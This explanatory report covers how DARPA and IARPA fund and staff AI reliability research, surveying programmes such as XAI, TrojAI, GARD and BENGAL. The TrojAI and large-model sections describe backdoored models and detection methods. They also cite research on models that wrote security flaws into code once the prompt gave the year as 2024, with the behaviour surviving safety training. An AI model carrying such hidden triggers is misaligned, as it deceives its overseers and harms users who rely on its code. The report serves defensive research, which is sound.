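# Who would carry out and manage government-funded AI alignment research

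## How defence research agencies get research done, and where alignment expertise sits

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to tell when they do not. It overlaps with research on interpretability (why a model produced a particular output) and robustness (how models behave under attack or in unfamiliar conditions). In July 2025 the White House asked for a government programme on these subjects, led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for research but has no laboratories of its own. Who would carry out the work therefore depends a good deal on how such an agency spends its money.

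### How a programme runs

The Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War, created DARPA in 1958, partly in response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), the agency had a little over 200 government employees, about 100 of them programme managers. It funds research at companies, universities, nonprofits and federal laboratories, and its budget for the 2026 fiscal year was $4.322 billion, according to DARPA. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, follows the same model for the intelligence agencies. IARPA does not deploy technology itself but hands its results to those agencies.

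The programme manager is the central figure, who designs a research programme, helps choose the teams, and steers or ends their work. At the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of university science, managers generally inherit programmes and pick projects using rankings from a panel of outside scientists. DARPA managers start new programmes and can choose whether to consult outside reviewers. Office directors and the DARPA director must agree before a project starts or stops, though the manager's view carries unusual weight. Managers stay for three to five years, and DARPA estimates that a quarter of them leave each year, which it regards as a source of urgency. The Congressional Research Service reports complaints that managers repeat old work because nobody remembers it, and that the posts may circulate within one network of researchers because current and former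 managers find their own successors.

An agency opens a programme to bidders by issuing a solicitation, a document that describes the research it wants and the rules for bidding. The usual kind is a broad agency announcement (BAA), which sets out a problem and leaves bidders to propose a method. The agency promises little at this stage. In a 2022 announcement for the B24IC programme, IARPA expected to make several awards but reserved the right to fund all, some, one or none of the proposals. Companies can also engage with IARPA by other routes. *IARPA Launches Solutions Marketplace to Streamline Industry Engagement* (Edwards, 2026) describes a digital platform that IARPA opened in July 2026 to connect companies with the intelligence agencies' needs.

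CLARA, a 2026 DARPA programme, is a fair example of the usual sequence. It aims to combine machine learning with automated reasoning so that engineers can verify an AI system's conclusions by proof. DARPA published the solicitation on February 10, and the programme manager presented the idea to possible bidders nine days later. Grosof (2026) labelled CLARA exploratory basic research in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*. Proposals were due on April 17, after an extension.

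Managers commonly divide a programme into technical areas, which are tasks that teams bid for separately. CLARA has two, one for developing the methods and one for a software library that composes them, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*. The work runs in two phases, a feasibility study and then a proof of concept, and DARPA (2026) capped each award at $2 million across both. That cap includes up to $60,000 in payments from two hackathons, and teams bidding to develop the methods had to budget as if they would win both.

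CLARA's second phase is an option, so the agency commits only to the first phase and decides later whether to pay for the second. Nuckols (2025) notes in *DARPA Contracting*, a presentation from the agency's contracts office, that DARPA usually exercises options without needing the performer's consent. During the first phase, a team works to milestones, files reports and talks regularly with the programme manager. If it runs late, it can ask for more time at no extra cost to the government. DARPA also makes small "seedling" awards to test ideas early, and these often shape later programmes.

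The agencies expect a good part of this work to fail. In Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* (2017), Jason Matheny, then IARPA's director, said the agency's rate of successful transfer to intelligence agencies was 70 percent. He thought it should be 50 percent, because a higher rate meant the problems were too easy.

A separate test and evaluation team, often from a government or affiliated laboratory, measures what the research teams produce. At IARPA the programme manager develops the evaluation criteria, according to IARPA's *A Day in the Life of a PM*, and IARPA lists independent testing among the fixed features of its programmes. The separation guards against a conflict of interest, since a laboratory is a poor judge of a method it invented. This matters more in alignment research. If a team reports that its tool finds hidden behaviour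 in a model, the cleanest check is to try the tool on a model in which somebody else has planted the behaviour.

### Performers and the agreements they sign

The agencies call a research team a performer. In a 2009 text on conflicts of interest, IARPA defined a performer as an individual or organisation that provides research and development services as a result of an IARPA solicitation, whatever the form of the award. Organisations often bid as a group, in which one member, the prime, holds the agreement with the agency and pays the others, the subawardees, to do parts of the work. According to the Pentagon's grant rules, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, the statute that sorts federal awards into types governs what a defence agency signs with a prime but not what the prime signs with its subawardees. A small nonprofit can therefore do defence-funded research without signing anything with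 the Pentagon, although the prime will normally pass some of the government's terms down to it.

Some institutions have a closer relationship with the government than ordinary bidders do. A federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC), such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, is a body that an outside organisation runs for a government sponsor over many years. A university affiliated research centre (UARC), such as the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins, is a university laboratory with a similar long-term relationship. Both can be performers and are natural candidates for the evaluator's job.

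The agreement takes one of four forms. Under a procurement contract, the government buys goods or services for its own benefit, subject to its purchasing rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation. A grant supports research for a public purpose, and the recipient carries it out largely without agency involvement. A cooperative agreement is similar, but agency staff take a substantial part in the work. An other transaction (OT) falls outside both the purchasing rules and the grant rules, and DARPA and the recipient can negotiate its clauses.

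DARPA's procurement contracts reimburse costs, so recipients need an accounting system that can pass a government audit. Nuckols thinks these contracts best suit traditional defence contractors. Grants and cooperative agreements suit universities, but many DARPA programmes cannot use them because the work involves prototypes or sensitive unclassified information.

OTs are for organisations that seldom deal with the government. Congress first gave DARPA the authority to use them in 1989. According to the Congressional Research Service, such authority generally exists because some commercial firms with leading technology cannot or will not work under the procurement rules. A prototype OT requires the performer to deliver a prototype, which need not be hardware. Under a research OT, the performer must by default pay half the cost, as far as practicable, which is a heavy burden for a nonprofit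 with no product to sell. IARPA offered only procurement contracts for B24IC, whereas some DARPA programmes use only prototype OTs, so an agency's choice of agreement favours some bidders before it reviews any proposals.

Most of DARPA's money goes to companies. The 2025 figures below come from *Preliminary federal obligations for research and experimental development, by agency and performer*, published by NCSES, the federal statistics office for science. The 2020 figures come from the Congressional Research Service, which took them from an earlier round of the same survey.

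| Kind of performer | Fiscal 2020, $ million | Fiscal 2025, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 2,300 (62%) | 3,051 (69%) |
| Universities and colleges | 668 (18%) | 719 (16%) |
| Federal agencies and laboratories | 396 (11%) | 291 (7%) |
| Other nonprofits | 146 (4%) | 162 (4%) |
| FFRDCs | 136 (4%) | 157 (4%) |
| Non-US performers | 53 (1%) | 24 (1%) |

These totals cover aircraft, sensors and biology as well as AI, so they are a weak guide to who would win work under an alignment programme. The university figure for 2025 also includes UARCs, so ordinary academic groups received less than 16 percent. Even so, the university share was far lower than at the NSF, where 79 percent of research money went to higher education that year.

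### Where alignment researchers work

Most people who work on alignment and interpretability are employed by frontier AI companies, safety nonprofits or universities. Frontier AI companies train the most capable general models, and the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Safety nonprofits are independent organisations that mainly research AI safety or alignment, such as Redwood Research and METR, both in Berkeley, California. University researchers usually work in small groups around a professor.

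Official sources don't give the number of alignment researchers in universities, frontier companies or government. NCSES breaks down DARPA's spending by the type of organisation doing the research, not by subject. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the guide for bidders to the US programme of the same name launched in 2026, lists all three groups as partners but doesn't estimate how many researchers each employs. Any exact figures for each group's share would therefore be guesses.

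The companies' advantage in equipment is much easier to document. DARPA's *I2O Office Wide Proposers Day* (2024), a set of slides from the Information Innovation Office, which then ran much of the agency's AI research, contrasts industry's "massive" access to data and computing power with the department's limited access. The slides put Facebook's stock of H100s, the Nvidia chips then widely used to train large models, at 350,000, and Princeton University's at 300, worth about $9 million. An award the size of CLARA's would have bought less than a quarter of Princeton's chips. Companies also have better access to models, because some of the most informative interpretability methods require seeing a model's internal workings, and normally only a company's own staff can see those of the leading commercial models.

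The same officials planned to work around the gap by forming partnerships with the companies to get access to their models, using openly available models as test beds, and keeping in touch with the companies, partly through DARPA alumni. They did not expect industry to solve the military's problems unaided, since companies work for profit and, in the officials' view, face lower stakes when a system fails. DARPA similarly argues in the AI Forge guide that firms neglect national security problems that have no immediate commercial payoff. That argument is persuasive for problems such as building an agent that must keep information at different classification levels apart. It is less persuasive for interpretability and control in general, which the frontier companies study for their own reasons, and DARPA does present the programme as a complement to commercial work.

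### The instruction of July 2025

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House released on July 23, 2025, recommended a technology development programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, led by DARPA in partnership with the NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing for a congressional hearing, describes the three subjects as understanding how AI systems work, keeping them under human control, and making them withstand attacks from adversaries. The plan gave a military reason for the programme. According to Breaking Defense, it said that engineers often cannot explain why a large language model gave a specific answer, which makes such models hard to use where lives are at stake.

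The recommendation does not use the word "alignment", but in the AI Forge guide DARPA includes under "control" the case of an agent whose learned goals diverge from what its operator intends. That is close to a textbook statement of the alignment problem.

Of the two partners, the NSF mostly funds universities, while CAISI tests advanced American and foreign models and is industry's main government contact for AI testing, so it already deals with the companies that employ many of the alignment specialists. CAISI is a unit of the standards agency NIST. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured and renamed it in June 2025.

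The White House's recommendation named the agencies but did not specify who would perform the research or manage the programme. Frontier companies and safety nonprofits might not want DARPA's money, or might be unable to accept its terms, in which case the work would fall to the universities and contractors that usually bid. Elsewhere in the plan, the White House urged agencies, including the Pentagon, to recruit top AI researchers. But DARPA would still have to find a manager who knows the field well enough to choose the programme's problems and tests, and who would leave a job in the field for three to five years.

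## The teams and managers of DARPA's Explainable AI and IARPA's TrojAI programmes

Two finished programmes funded research similar to what the White House requested in 2025, and both left a public record of who did the work. DARPA's Explainable AI programme (XAI) ran from 2017 to 2021 and paid for methods that help people understand why a machine-learning system reached a decision. IARPA's TrojAI programme started in 2020 and paid for methods of finding behaviour that an attacker has hidden in a model. No frontier AI company is listed as a prime contractor or a partner in either programme.

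### Explainable AI

According to XAITK, the website for the programme's software toolkit, DARPA planned XAI in 2015. The programme manager, David Gunning, briefed possible bidders in August 2016. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) told them to expect 8 to 12 teams building explainable systems, each costing roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year. A team could be one institution or a partnership, with any mix of university and industry researchers, but it needed one research group in machine learning and another in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Gunning also wanted a team to study the psychology of explanation. He expected mainly universities to do that work, but it was open to others.

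DARPA chose 11 development teams and gave the psychology work to a twelfth, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC). Work began in May 2017. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes an 18-month first phase, in which each team demonstrated its system on a problem it chose, and a 30-month second phase for further evaluations. The US Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

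Gunning's later slides, also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017), list the partners and lead researchers of every team. The table groups the teams by the type of organisation leading them and adds one partner that Charles River Analytics identified.

| Prime | Type | Main partners |
|---|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley | University | Boston University, University of Amsterdam, Kitware (company) |
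| University of California, Los Angeles | University | Oregon State, Michigan State |
| Oregon State University | University | None listed |
| Carnegie Mellon University | University | Stanford |
| University of Texas at Dallas | University | UCLA, Texas A&M, Indian Institute of Technology Delhi |
| Texas A&M University | University | Washington State |
| Rutgers University | University | None listed |
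| Charles River Analytics | Company | University of Massachusetts, Brown, Roth Cognitive Engineering (company) |
| PARC | Company | Carnegie Mellon, Michigan, Edinburgh, Army Cyber Institute |
| Raytheon BBN | Defence contractor | Georgia Tech, MIT, University of Texas at Austin |
| SRI International | Nonprofit research institute | Toronto, Guelph, University of California, San Diego |
| IHMC (psychology) | Nonprofit research institute | MacroCognition (company), Michigan Tech |

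Universities led seven of the 11 development teams, a much larger role than they have in DARPA's research spending overall. The other four teams, led by companies or nonprofits, each included at least one university. Gunning had invited any combination of organisations, but explainable AI was still studied largely in universities in 2017, and the programme drew mostly universities.

Foreign universities also took part, as partners of American prime contractors. The University of Amsterdam worked under Berkeley, Edinburgh under PARC, Toronto and Guelph under SRI, and the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi under the University of Texas at Dallas. The slides do not give the value of their work. The IHMC team also listed a researcher from Middlesex University in London.

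The only award size on record is from Charles River Analytics, a Massachusetts company that develops intelligent systems, which valued its four-year contract at close to $8 million. That is about $2 million a year, the top of the range that Gunning had given bidders, and the money had to cover work by the company, two universities and a small engineering firm. If all 11 teams' awards fell within his range, the development work alone cost between $35 million and $88 million over four years.

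A university group could work on the teams' test problems without a company's resources or models. Berkeley's team used driving simulators and the strategy game StarCraft II, Carnegie Mellon's used Atari games, and several others used public collections of images and questions.

The performers and the evaluator were less separate than the usual description of a DARPA programme implies. In the first phase, the Naval Research Laboratory wrote a framework for the experiments, with help from IHMC, and each team then ran its own experiments. The teams compared how well people did a task with a system that explained itself, with the same system giving partial or no explanations, and with an ordinary system that could not explain itself. They also measured whether users could predict the system's behaviour and whether they trusted it when they should. The evaluation group included the laboratory's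 own staff, a professor from the University of California, Riverside, and two people from Knexus, a contractor.

Gunning originally planned for the evaluator to set common problems for every team in the second phase. DARPA dropped that plan in favour of testing across many subject areas, and the evaluators instead scored the quality of each team's user study. About 12,700 people took part in those studies. The change probably suited the research, since tools for drone operators and image analysts have little in common. But without common problems, nobody can use the results to rank the university teams against the contractors.

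The people who ran the programme concluded that the most effective teams combined computer scientists with specialists in human-computer interaction or experimental psychology. Gunning had required this mixture from the start. The psychology team produced a descriptive account of how explanations work, which the evaluators used, but not the computational model that DARPA had also requested.

### TrojAI

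A trojan, or backdoor, is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so the model behaves normally in testing. IARPA's web page *TrojAI* gives the example of a system that sorts people in images into soldiers and civilians, which an attacker has trained to label anyone with a military patch a civilian. Of the problems the older programmes addressed, TrojAI's is the closest in form to a central worry in alignment, that a model might behave well while people are checking it and differently afterwards.

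IARPA held a briefing for TrojAI bidders in February 2019, published the solicitation on May 2 and closed it on July 25. Work started in 2020. IARPA had planned a two-year effort, according to its *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), but in 2022 it added a second phase, which extended detection to more kinds of AI and introduced mitigation, meaning trying to remove a trojan while keeping the model useful. The research teams finished in December 2024. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), came out in January 2026 and lists the participants and results.

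| Organisation | Role | Type | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARM | Prime | Chip-design company | University of California, San Diego; University of Maryland, Baltimore County |
| International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) | Prime | Nonprofit research institute | None listed |
| Peraton Labs | Prime | Defence contractor | Purdue, University of Massachusetts, Indiana University Bloomington |
| SRI International | Prime | Nonprofit research institute | Boston University, Stony Brook |
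| NIST | Tester | Federal standards agency | |
| Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory | Tester | UARC | |
| Software Engineering Institute | Tester | FFRDC at Carnegie Mellon | |
| Sandia National Laboratories | Tester | FFRDC | |

No university held a prime award, although seven worked under one. SRI was the only organisation to be a prime in both programmes.

Universities still appear to have supplied much of the winning research. The testers ranked the teams' detectors in a series of rounds. In six of the first nine, the best single detector on models that no team had seen came from a group labelled Perspecta-PurdueRutgers. Perspecta was the contractor whose research arm became Peraton Labs. The final report credits a Purdue and Massachusetts group with several of the programme's trigger inversion methods, which work backwards from a model to find the input that sets off its hidden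 behaviour. Reese and colleagues considered trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds. The label does not establish who wrote the software, but it suggests that a contractor's main contribution can be to hold the agreement while academics, as its subawardees, do much of the science.

### How outsiders could take part in TrojAI

The testers gave each team a training set of models, about half of them containing trojans, with labels showing which ones did. The teams used these models to build a detector, a program that estimates the probability that a model contains a trojan. NIST withheld two other sets, the test set and the holdout set. Results on the test set appeared on a public leaderboard, so teams could improve their detectors in response. The testers used the holdout set to check whether a detector had merely adapted to the test set.

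NIST kept the test models hidden, so the teams had to submit their software for NIST to run. A team packed its detector into a container, a single file holding a program and everything it needs to run, and uploaded it to a Google Drive folder. NIST's server checked for new files about every ten minutes, ran each one on the hidden models inside a virtual machine with no network connection, and posted the score. The testers considered sending the test models to the teams but rejected the idea because people might have inspected the models by hand, and IARPA wanted a tool that works automatically.

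The same arrangement opened the programme to groups without an award. NIST could score an outside team's detector without giving the team the test data, and the virtual machines protected NIST's computers from the team's code. Teams registered with the name of a contact at their institution whom NIST could call if the software caused problems. IARPA published the training models for anyone to use, and in 2024 it was still inviting other researchers to submit their own methods.

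Few outsiders seem to have submitted to the TrojAI leaderboard, although the programme manager Kristopher Reese and his colleagues had hoped to involve more of the wider research community. They do not say why, but the workload is a plausible reason. Research code usually needs its author at hand, and even the paid teams struggled to make theirs run unattended on a remote server. Outside groups had to do the same work and cover their computing bills without any money from IARPA. Outsiders made more use of the datasets. In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'*, Reese cited work by Britain's Alan Turing Institute, which had used TrojAI data without taking part in the programme. He also counted more than 150 publications by the paid research and testing teams.

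TrojAI's open leaderboard is a useful precedent for safety nonprofits that cannot or will not sign an agreement with an intelligence agency. Such a group could have tested its ideas on government models and published a score. It would still have needed to fund its own researchers, so an open leaderboard is a poor substitute for an award.

The testers ran the server and also studied where the detectors failed. Researchers at the Johns Hopkins laboratory looked at clean models that at least half the teams had wrongly flagged, which in most rounds made up 4 to 14 percent of the clean models. They suspected that some of these models had picked up weaknesses of their own in training, which a detector could mistake for sabotage. Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute tried the four best language-model detectors on trojans that fired less reliably than those in the official test. All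 four had perfect scores on the official set, but on the new one, which had only 12 models, their scores varied widely and the worst did about as well as guessing.

### Did it help to have several teams?

TrojAI's testers asked whether the government had benefited from paying several teams to do the same job. One group of analysts took the best detectors from round 3, which used image models, and round 6, which used models that judge whether a review is positive or negative. They combined the detectors' answers, first within each team and then across teams, and scored the combinations by cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident wrong answers. Lower scores are better, and a detector that always answered "50 percent" would score 0.69. The analysts did not name the teams.

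| Detectors combined | Round 3 loss (number of detectors) | Round 6 loss (number of detectors) |
|---|---|---|
| All eligible detectors | 0.148 (17) | 0.203 (7) |
| Small selection from several teams | 0.149 (5) | 0.218 (4) |
| Team A only | 0.295 (5) | None eligible |
| Team B only | 0.233 (9) | 0.280 (4) |
| Team C only | 0.380 (3) | 0.329 (3) |

Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from Team B alone in both comparisons, and the advantage did not come from using more detectors. In round 3, five detectors from three teams beat nine from Team B. In round 6, four from two teams beat four from Team B. The analysts concluded that the participation of several teams seemed crucial to the programme's success.

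That is a strong conclusion to draw from two rounds, when the programme produced 27 datasets. A separate analysis in the same report tested two other ways of combining detectors on the first nine rounds. On the data used to build the combinations, one of them beat the best single detector every time. On the holdout models, that happened in only five of the nine rounds, and in round 8 one combination scored 0.701, slightly worse than guessing. The analysts judged the best individual detector more reliable. In round 6, which both studies covered, combining detectors worked with one statistical method and failed with the others, so the benefit of a mixed group depends partly on how well the results are merged.

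The teams' detectors were also more alike than an agency might want. In every round, the answers of different detectors were strongly correlated, with averages between 0.68 and 0.87, where 1 means perfect agreement. Many of these detectors were successive versions from one team, which partly explains the similarity. But Reese and colleagues also report that the programme settled on two methods, trigger inversion and weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. The case for funding several teams depends on them making different mistakes, so an agency gains more from a new team with an unfamiliar approach than from one that adds to the existing methods.

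### Large models and the missing frontier companies

TrojAI's clearest gap was in the largest models. Reese and colleagues list frontier models, such as those with more than seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), among the subjects they did not cover. That boundary is approximate, because they also report building models with up to nine billion. Only 194 of the 19,264 models in the official datasets belonged to the three language-model rounds. Reese and colleagues describe today's large language models as an unsolved security problem, for which the traditional detection methods are too slow and out of date.

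The choice of performers is one possible explanation. A frontier company would have brought researchers who train such models every day, and some relevant work did come from one. The final report's survey of the field describes Anthropic-led research on models that behaved helpfully until the prompt indicated that the year was 2024, then inserted security flaws into code. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models. Anthropic, which was not a TrojAI performer, published this research in January 2024, while TrojAI was still running.

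Much of the size limit, however, came from the government's side of the programme. The testers supplied the models that the performers' detectors examined, and each evaluation machine at first had one graphics processor with 32 gigabytes of memory. NIST later moved to four processors with 40 gigabytes each. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 gigabytes at the precision developers commonly use, so it would have nearly filled all four. Building the test sets would have been harder still, since the testers had to train many clean and sabotaged versions of every model. A fifth performer from a frontier company would have submitted its detector to the same machines.

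When bidding for TrojAI closed in July 2019, the newest prominent language model was OpenAI's GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters. The programme could not begin serious work on large language models until Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, and TrojAI's first dataset of these models is dated April 2024. Meta therefore did more to widen TrojAI's scope by releasing LLaMA than it could easily have done by winning an award in 2019.

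A frontier company would probably have helped most by working with the testers, either lending computing power or letting detectors run on its own models behind its own security. This would have required changes to TrojAI's design, because IARPA published its training models, which a company would be unlikely to allow with its best commercial models, and the most effective detectors needed access to a model's internals. But the sequestered tests already ran detectors on a server that held the models, and a company could host such a server itself while a government laboratory chose the tests.

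All of this is inference, since neither programme offers a comparison case. Agencies do not normally publish the names of losing bidders, so an outsider cannot tell whether frontier companies lost, never bid or never considered bidding. TrojAI's award sizes are also missing, so it is impossible to judge whether the money would have interested a company with billions to spend on research. XAI is even less informative, because DARPA chose its teams before large language models existed in their current form and the programme's test problems suited universities well.

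### The people who ran the programmes

Both programmes changed managers before they ended. XAI took about six years from the first plans to the end, longer than a manager's usual term, and Gunning managed it from the start to its midpoint in 2019. He was on his third tour at DARPA, on loan from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a federal research centre. On earlier tours he had managed the project that produced Siri, the voice assistant, and a command system that the US Army used in Iraq and Afghanistan. Gunning and Aha also list posts at PARC, the Air Force's research laboratory and several technology companies. He had master's degrees in computer science and cognitive psychology, which may help explain why XAI had a psychology team. He also worked at Facebook's AI group, probably after leaving DARPA, since the 2019 biography does not mention it. He had retired by the time XAI ended.

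His successor, Matt Turek, had joined DARPA in July 2018 from Kitware, where he led a computer-vision team. He later became deputy director of the Information Innovation Office.

IARPA's *Our Program Managers*, a staff page archived in December 2020, confirms that Jeff Alstott managed TrojAI in its first year. He came from research rather than the defence industry. According to Aspen Security Forum's *Jeff Alstott*, he has a Cambridge doctorate on complex networks and had worked at MIT, the Singapore University of Technology and Design, the World Bank and the University of Chicago. After IARPA he moved into policy. SCAI's *Jeff Alstott* (2025), a biography for a Singapore conference on AI, lists two White House posts on technology and national security, after which he became founding director of a centre on technology and security policy at the research organisation RAND. By then he was also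 running a technology forecasting programme at the National Science Foundation.

Kristopher Reese had taken over TrojAI by February 2024 and managed it through to the final report. IARPA's article from that month and the SIGNAL Media interview name him as the programme's manager but do not describe his earlier career.

Gunning had been a programme director at PARC, which won an XAI award. Turek had worked at Kitware, a partner on Berkeley's team, although DARPA had chosen the teams more than a year before he arrived. Neither connection shows favouritism, and such links will occur anyway in a field with few experts. But they fit a complaint recorded by the Congressional Research Service that these posts circulate within one network of researchers.

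People also move from performer to manager. Susmit Jha worked on trojan detection in SRI's TrojAI team and co-wrote its final report. According to DARPA's page *Susmit Jha*, he was a technical director at SRI and sat on a DARPA study group from 2023 to 2025. He joined the Information Innovation Office as a programme manager in August 2025, the month after the White House made its request.

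## Who has worked on later defence programmes on AI reliability

Since 2019 DARPA and IARPA have opened six more programmes on AI reliability, the earliest while XAI was still running. Public records and announcements identify 27 organisations that worked on them. Google, in a supporting role, is the only frontier AI company among the 27, and none is a safety nonprofit. Frontier companies played a larger part in the AI Cyber Challenge, a DARPA software security competition, where they supplied models to the competing teams.

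### Attacks on AI and proofs of its behaviour

The Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception programme (GARD) looked for defences against inputs that fool machine-learning systems. Biometric Update's *Intel takes the lead on DARPA effort to end machine-learning spoofing* describes one such attack, in which the security firm McAfee used a piece of black tape to make a Tesla's software read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. DARPA published the solicitation, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, in February 2019. DARPA planned to make several research awards and one evaluation award, and was willing to use any type of agreement.

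Intel was the prime contractor on a four-year project with Georgia Tech. The technology publication Protocol, quoted in Slashdot's *DARPA is Pouring Millions Into a New AI Defense Program*, reported that DARPA had selected 17 organisations, including Intel, Georgia Tech, IBM, SRI International, Johns Hopkins, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. The University of Maryland had its own cooperative agreement. According to HigherGov, a database of government awards, DARPA first committed $186,000 for a year, then extended the work to May 2024 and raised the total to $3.1 million.

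Google's part in GARD became public in December 2021, when DARPA released free tools for testing defences. DARPA (2021) credited them to researchers from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research. Google contributed a set of "test dummies", defences with known flaws that researchers could practise breaking. Bruce Draper, then the programme manager, wanted researchers to evaluate their own work better, because they often believed that a defence worked widely when a small change to the attack would defeat it. DARPA counts the Google staff among its "GARD researchers" but does not specify whether the company held an award, worked under another organisation's award or helped for free. IBM contributed a software library that it had developed earlier and that GARD improved, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers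 to Defend Against Attacks*.

DARPA's Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) programme aims to make autonomous systems trustworthy by combining neural networks, which learn from data, with symbolic reasoning, which follows explicit rules. DARPA invited proposals in June 2022 and announced the teams in September 2023. Its *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) lists eight organisations developing the algorithms: UCLA, Central Florida, Carnegie Mellon, Vanderbilt, Berkeley, Monash University in Australia, SRI and the aerospace company Collins. SRI, Vanderbilt, Berkeley and Collins also work out how to collect evidence that a system is correct and how to estimate the risk to a mission. Systems & Technology Research, a defence technology company, develops the military use cases, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory tests the results. The work starts in game environments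 and should end with a live exercise in which a system carries out a surveillance mission by itself.

### Programmes on large language models

IARPA's BENGAL is the closest of the six to current work on language models. It aims to find and reduce the weaknesses that make these models risky for intelligence analysis, such as invented answers, leaks of sensitive information and reliance on corrupted sources. IARPA's *BENGAL* lists five prime contractors: Carnegie Mellon, Columbia, the University of Pennsylvania, the University of Southern California and IBM. Los Alamos National Laboratory, an FFRDC, does the testing.

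IARPA issued the solicitation in November 2023, with proposals due in February 2024. It planned two 12-month phases, with the second depending on the success of the first (IARPA, *Using BENGAL to Reveal Large Language Models’ Stripes*, 2023). Sources disagree on when the work began. Hansen, a reporter for the trade publication MeriTalk, wrote in 2024 that IARPA had picked the performers and that the programme had started that year, but IARPA gives 2026 as the start. The performers wrote their proposals when ChatGPT was little more than a year old and, if IARPA's date is right, began work about two years later.

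Before IARPA chose the contractors for BENGAL, it published a list of interested organisations to help bidders find partners. The *BENGAL Teaming Information Summary* describes the skills each organisation had and the skills it lacked. It lists 21 organisations, nine of them universities. The others include GE's aerospace laboratory and CalypsoAI, a company selling security tools for AI. None is a frontier AI company or a safety nonprofit. However, only one of the five eventual prime contractors, Columbia, is on the list, so an organisation's absence is weak evidence that it did not bid.

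DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Quantified programme (AIQ) seeks mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do and when it will fail. DARPA's *Creating the AIQ Test* (2024) invited proposals in May 2024, and DARPA is working with NIST on the programme. The research teams develop theories that predict how a model will behave, and a separate contractor, Kitware, checks the predictions by experiment. SRI won a research contract worth $1.77 million in May 2025, according to SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025). SRI is the only research team on record, although Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) mentions a large number of teams.

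Kitware intends to test the theories on current, full-scale models and to use openly available ones where it can. This reduces the need for a frontier company's cooperation, because a university team can study the internals of an open model without permission. The lack of a frontier company on the team matters only where open models differ from the best commercial ones in ways that affect the result.

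### Military systems and high-assurance AI

DARPA's SABER programme, announced in March 2025 in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield*, aims to find out how well AI-enabled military systems withstand attack outside the laboratory. Its known performers are Kitware and two large defence contractors, Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reports contracts of $4.7 million for Lockheed Martin and $3.9 million for BAE Systems. In May 2026, Kitware announced a two-year, $4 million contract to write software and take part in field tests.

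DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes a plan to combine the winning bidders into a single "AI red team", a group that attacks a system to expose its weaknesses. TrojAI's performers, by contrast, competed to solve one problem. SABER's targets include an autonomous ground vehicle and a drone, each with several sensors. A bidder with expertise only in hacking asked whether it could win without knowing about physical attacks, such as objects that confuse a camera, and DARPA replied that it would "definitely be competitive". This structure suits a small specialist organisation better than one in which every team must cover the whole problem, though SABER's field tests of military vehicles are very different from what most safety nonprofits do.

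The count excludes CLARA, the 2026 programme on combining machine learning with automated reasoning, because its programme page lists no performers. DARPA (2026) set June 16 as the target date for awards and June 22 for the start of work.

### How often frontier companies and safety nonprofits appear

The table lists the organisations that received an award directly from an agency or that an agency named as its tester.

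| Programme | Organisation | Type | Role | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARD | Intel | Company | Research | Value not published |
| GARD | University of Maryland | University | Research | $3.1 million |
| ANSR | UCLA | University | Research | $2.8 million over three years |
| ANSR | Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory | UARC | Tester | Up to $5.5 million over four years |
| AIQ | SRI International | Nonprofit research institute | Research | $1.8 million |
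| AIQ | Kitware | Company | Tester | $3.7 million |
| SABER | Lockheed Martin | Defence contractor | Research | $4.7 million |
| SABER | BAE Systems | Defence contractor | Research | $3.9 million |
| SABER | Kitware | Company | Research | $4 million over two years |
| BENGAL | Carnegie Mellon, Columbia, Pennsylvania, Southern California | Universities | Research | Values not published |
| BENGAL | IBM | Company | Research | Value not published |
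| BENGAL | Los Alamos National Laboratory | FFRDC | Tester | Value not published |

Six of the 12 confirmed research primes are universities, five are companies and one is SRI. The mix varies with the type of work. Four of BENGAL's five primes are universities, while SABER's known performers are all companies. AI Forge focuses on interpretability and control, so its subject is closer to BENGAL's than to SABER's.

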